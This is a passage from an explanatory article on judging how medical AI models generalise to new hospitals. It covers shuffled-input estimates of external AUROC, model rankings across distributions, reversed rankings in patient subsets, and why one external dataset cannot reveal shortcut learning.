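For the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, the internal AUROC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUROC was 0.63, which gives an estimate of 0.72 (the published figure is 0.73, presumably because it was rounded at a later step). The observed AUROC was 0.73 on the CheXpert X-rays and 0.76 on the NIH X-rays. The table gives all 11 comparisons, and its last column is the estimate minus the observed external score.

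| Training data | External data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | External | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
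| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Another hospital network | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| CT scans for diagnosis | CT scans for treatment planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| ECGs | Another ECG collection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Lung sounds | Another collection | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Discharge summaries | Another hospital network | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | +0.01 |

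Ong Ly and colleagues report an average error of −0.04. Positive and negative errors can cancel in an average, so the mean absolute error measures accuracy better. It is 0.05 across the 11 rows, only slightly larger, because most of the errors are in the same direction. Using the internal score as the estimate would give a mean absolute error of 0.17.

The estimates are less impressive when compared with a constant guess. Most of the external scores are close together, so guessing their average of 0.68 for every row would give a mean absolute error of 0.06. A developer could not have known that average in advance, but these results are still weak evidence that the method can distinguish models that will do well elsewhere from those that won't. On the CheXpert rows, the internal score was closer to the external result than the estimate was.

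The ECG row shows how the method can fail. The formula gives 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.5 = 0.52, close to guessing, but the model's external AUROC was 0.70. The external collection had only 157 patients, but even the lower end of the AUROC's 95% interval, 0.62, is well above the estimate. One of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the voltages on an ECG. Shuffling the time points leaves those voltages in the data, so the shuffled model may have learned a real sign of disease.

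Pixel brightness can also carry real evidence. Fluid in the lungs looks white on an X-ray, so a larger share of bright pixels may indicate disease at any hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues tested the shuffled models on shuffled external data to check how much of their performance carried over. The average AUROC was 0.52, which suggests that most of what the models had learned was specific to the original source. The ECG model was the exception, at 0.60, or 0.10 above chance. Adding that 0.10 back would raise its estimate only to 0.62, so something else must explain the rest of the error.

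A likely reason is that the ordinary model may not use everything a shuffled model can learn. Suppose an ECG model relies only on the shape of the heartbeat and has an AUROC of 0.90 at every hospital. If a different model could reach 0.88 at the first hospital from the voltages alone, the formula would predict 0.52 elsewhere. It subtracts the second model's performance above chance as though the ordinary model relied on the same information.

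The opposite error occurs when shuffling destroys a shortcut. Shuffling turns a hospital's text marker into scattered bright pixels, and two markers with different lettering may contain almost the same number of them. The shuffled model then cannot use the lettering, although the ordinary model can, so the estimate is too high. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that structural shortcuts can escape detection and that actual performance can be lower than their estimate. They suggest that developers who know more about the task could alter the images in other ways, such as masking the lungs to test a pneumonia model.

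Their experiments also show that combining data from different hospitals does not necessarily help. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of 0.73 on CheXpert. Adding the NIH X-rays to the training data lowered this to 0.69, while the shuffled AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.68.

### Does the i.i.d. score rank models correctly?

An inflated score might still be useful for choosing between models if the best model on the i.i.d. test were also the best elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this was often roughly true. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. On a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points usually lay close to a straight line.

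Models that did better on the original test data tended to do better on new data too, although their accuracy on the new data was often lower. For models trained on ImageNet and tested on new photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way, a line relating the two accuracies had an R² of 0.996. R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife camera photographs from new places, it was 0.881 for pretrained networks and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. But a line through models with a wide range of accuracies can fit well even if the order of the best few changes, and developers usually choose among the best few.

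Miller and colleagues also found an exception in Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one, so the i.i.d. score was almost useless for choosing among them.

Teney and colleagues found that the ranking could even reverse on the same collection. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks from ten random starting points each, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, longer training tended to raise accuracy on the original hospitals slightly and lower it at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. As accuracy on the original hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose, then fell.

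Miller and colleagues found that models stayed on the same line throughout training on CIFAR-10, so the effect of longer training depends on the data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to check for the linear pattern without target labels. The developer measures how often pairs of models agree on the original data and on unlabelled target data. If these agreement rates lie on a line, the developer assumes that accuracy lies on the same line and uses it to convert each i.i.d. score into an estimated target accuracy. Shared shortcuts could break that assumption, since two models that rely on the same background can agree on a conflicting case and both be wrong.

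### A reversed ranking within the external data

Even when the overall ranking of models carries over to the target population, it may not hold in every part of that population. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks on four X-ray collections to recognise abnormal findings, then tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 external images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

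Jarvis (2026) overstates the study's evidence in the *MIT News* article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reporting that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The percentage comes from the largest subsets of patients on which the correlation between models' performance at the first hospital and their performance on the subset was below −0.3. A negative correlation means that models that did better at the first hospital tended to do worse on the subset as a whole, not that the best model was the worst or that it did worse on each patient.

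Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset with an algorithm that gave each image a score for inclusion and adjusted the scores to make the correlation as low as possible. Such a subset can include many images that don't contribute to the reversal. If every model classified 50,000 of the 55,000 images correctly, only the other 5,000 would determine which models did better. The size of the subset therefore doesn't measure how many patients the better models served worse.

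Several checks suggest that the reversal is real. The researchers used some networks to select images and others to calculate the final correlation. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. The reversal weakened but remained when the two sets of networks had different architectures. Networks with better internal performance also did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

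The checks don't prove that spurious features caused the reversal. Wrong labels could have contributed, because a better model is more likely to classify a mislabelled image correctly and be marked wrong. The size of the effect also varies between datasets. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 contained only 6% of the external images. An overall ranking can therefore help in choosing a model for the whole external population, but a hospital that mainly treats one group of patients would need results for that group.

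### Why one external dataset is not enough

External datasets can share a shortcut with the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. All the models were trained on SQuAD, a popular collection of such questions. The researchers measured reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase that appears near words from the question. For each shortcut, they compared a model's accuracy on the SQuAD validation questions that the shortcut could solve with its accuracy on the rest.

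They then ranked the models by this reliance and by their accuracy on five external datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when unrelated. The ranking on the ordinary SQuAD test had a τ of 0.70 with the shortcut ranking. Among the external datasets, τ was above 0.8 for TriviaQA but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Choosing the top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could mean choosing one that relied on the shortcuts 23% more.

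The comparison covers only five shortcuts, and it may favour the SQuAD test because the researchers measured reliance on shortcuts using the same SQuAD questions. Still, the large differences between external datasets show that a dataset is not necessarily a good test for shortcuts just because it comes from a different source.

Shared shortcuts are part of the reason. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each external dataset and found that the TriviaQA and SearchQA models each relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. Yet TriviaQA was the best external dataset for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts, and SearchQA was one of the worst. So a developer can't predict how useful a dataset will be as a test just by checking whether it contains the same shortcuts.

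Testing at a single external hospital also cannot show how scores vary between hospitals, however many patients it supplies. Testing at several hospitals with different equipment, patients and disease rates can show this variation, and is more likely to include a hospital where the shortcut fails. Even so, those hospitals may not represent the next one. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, describes growing calls to test a model at each site before deployment and to keep checking it afterwards.
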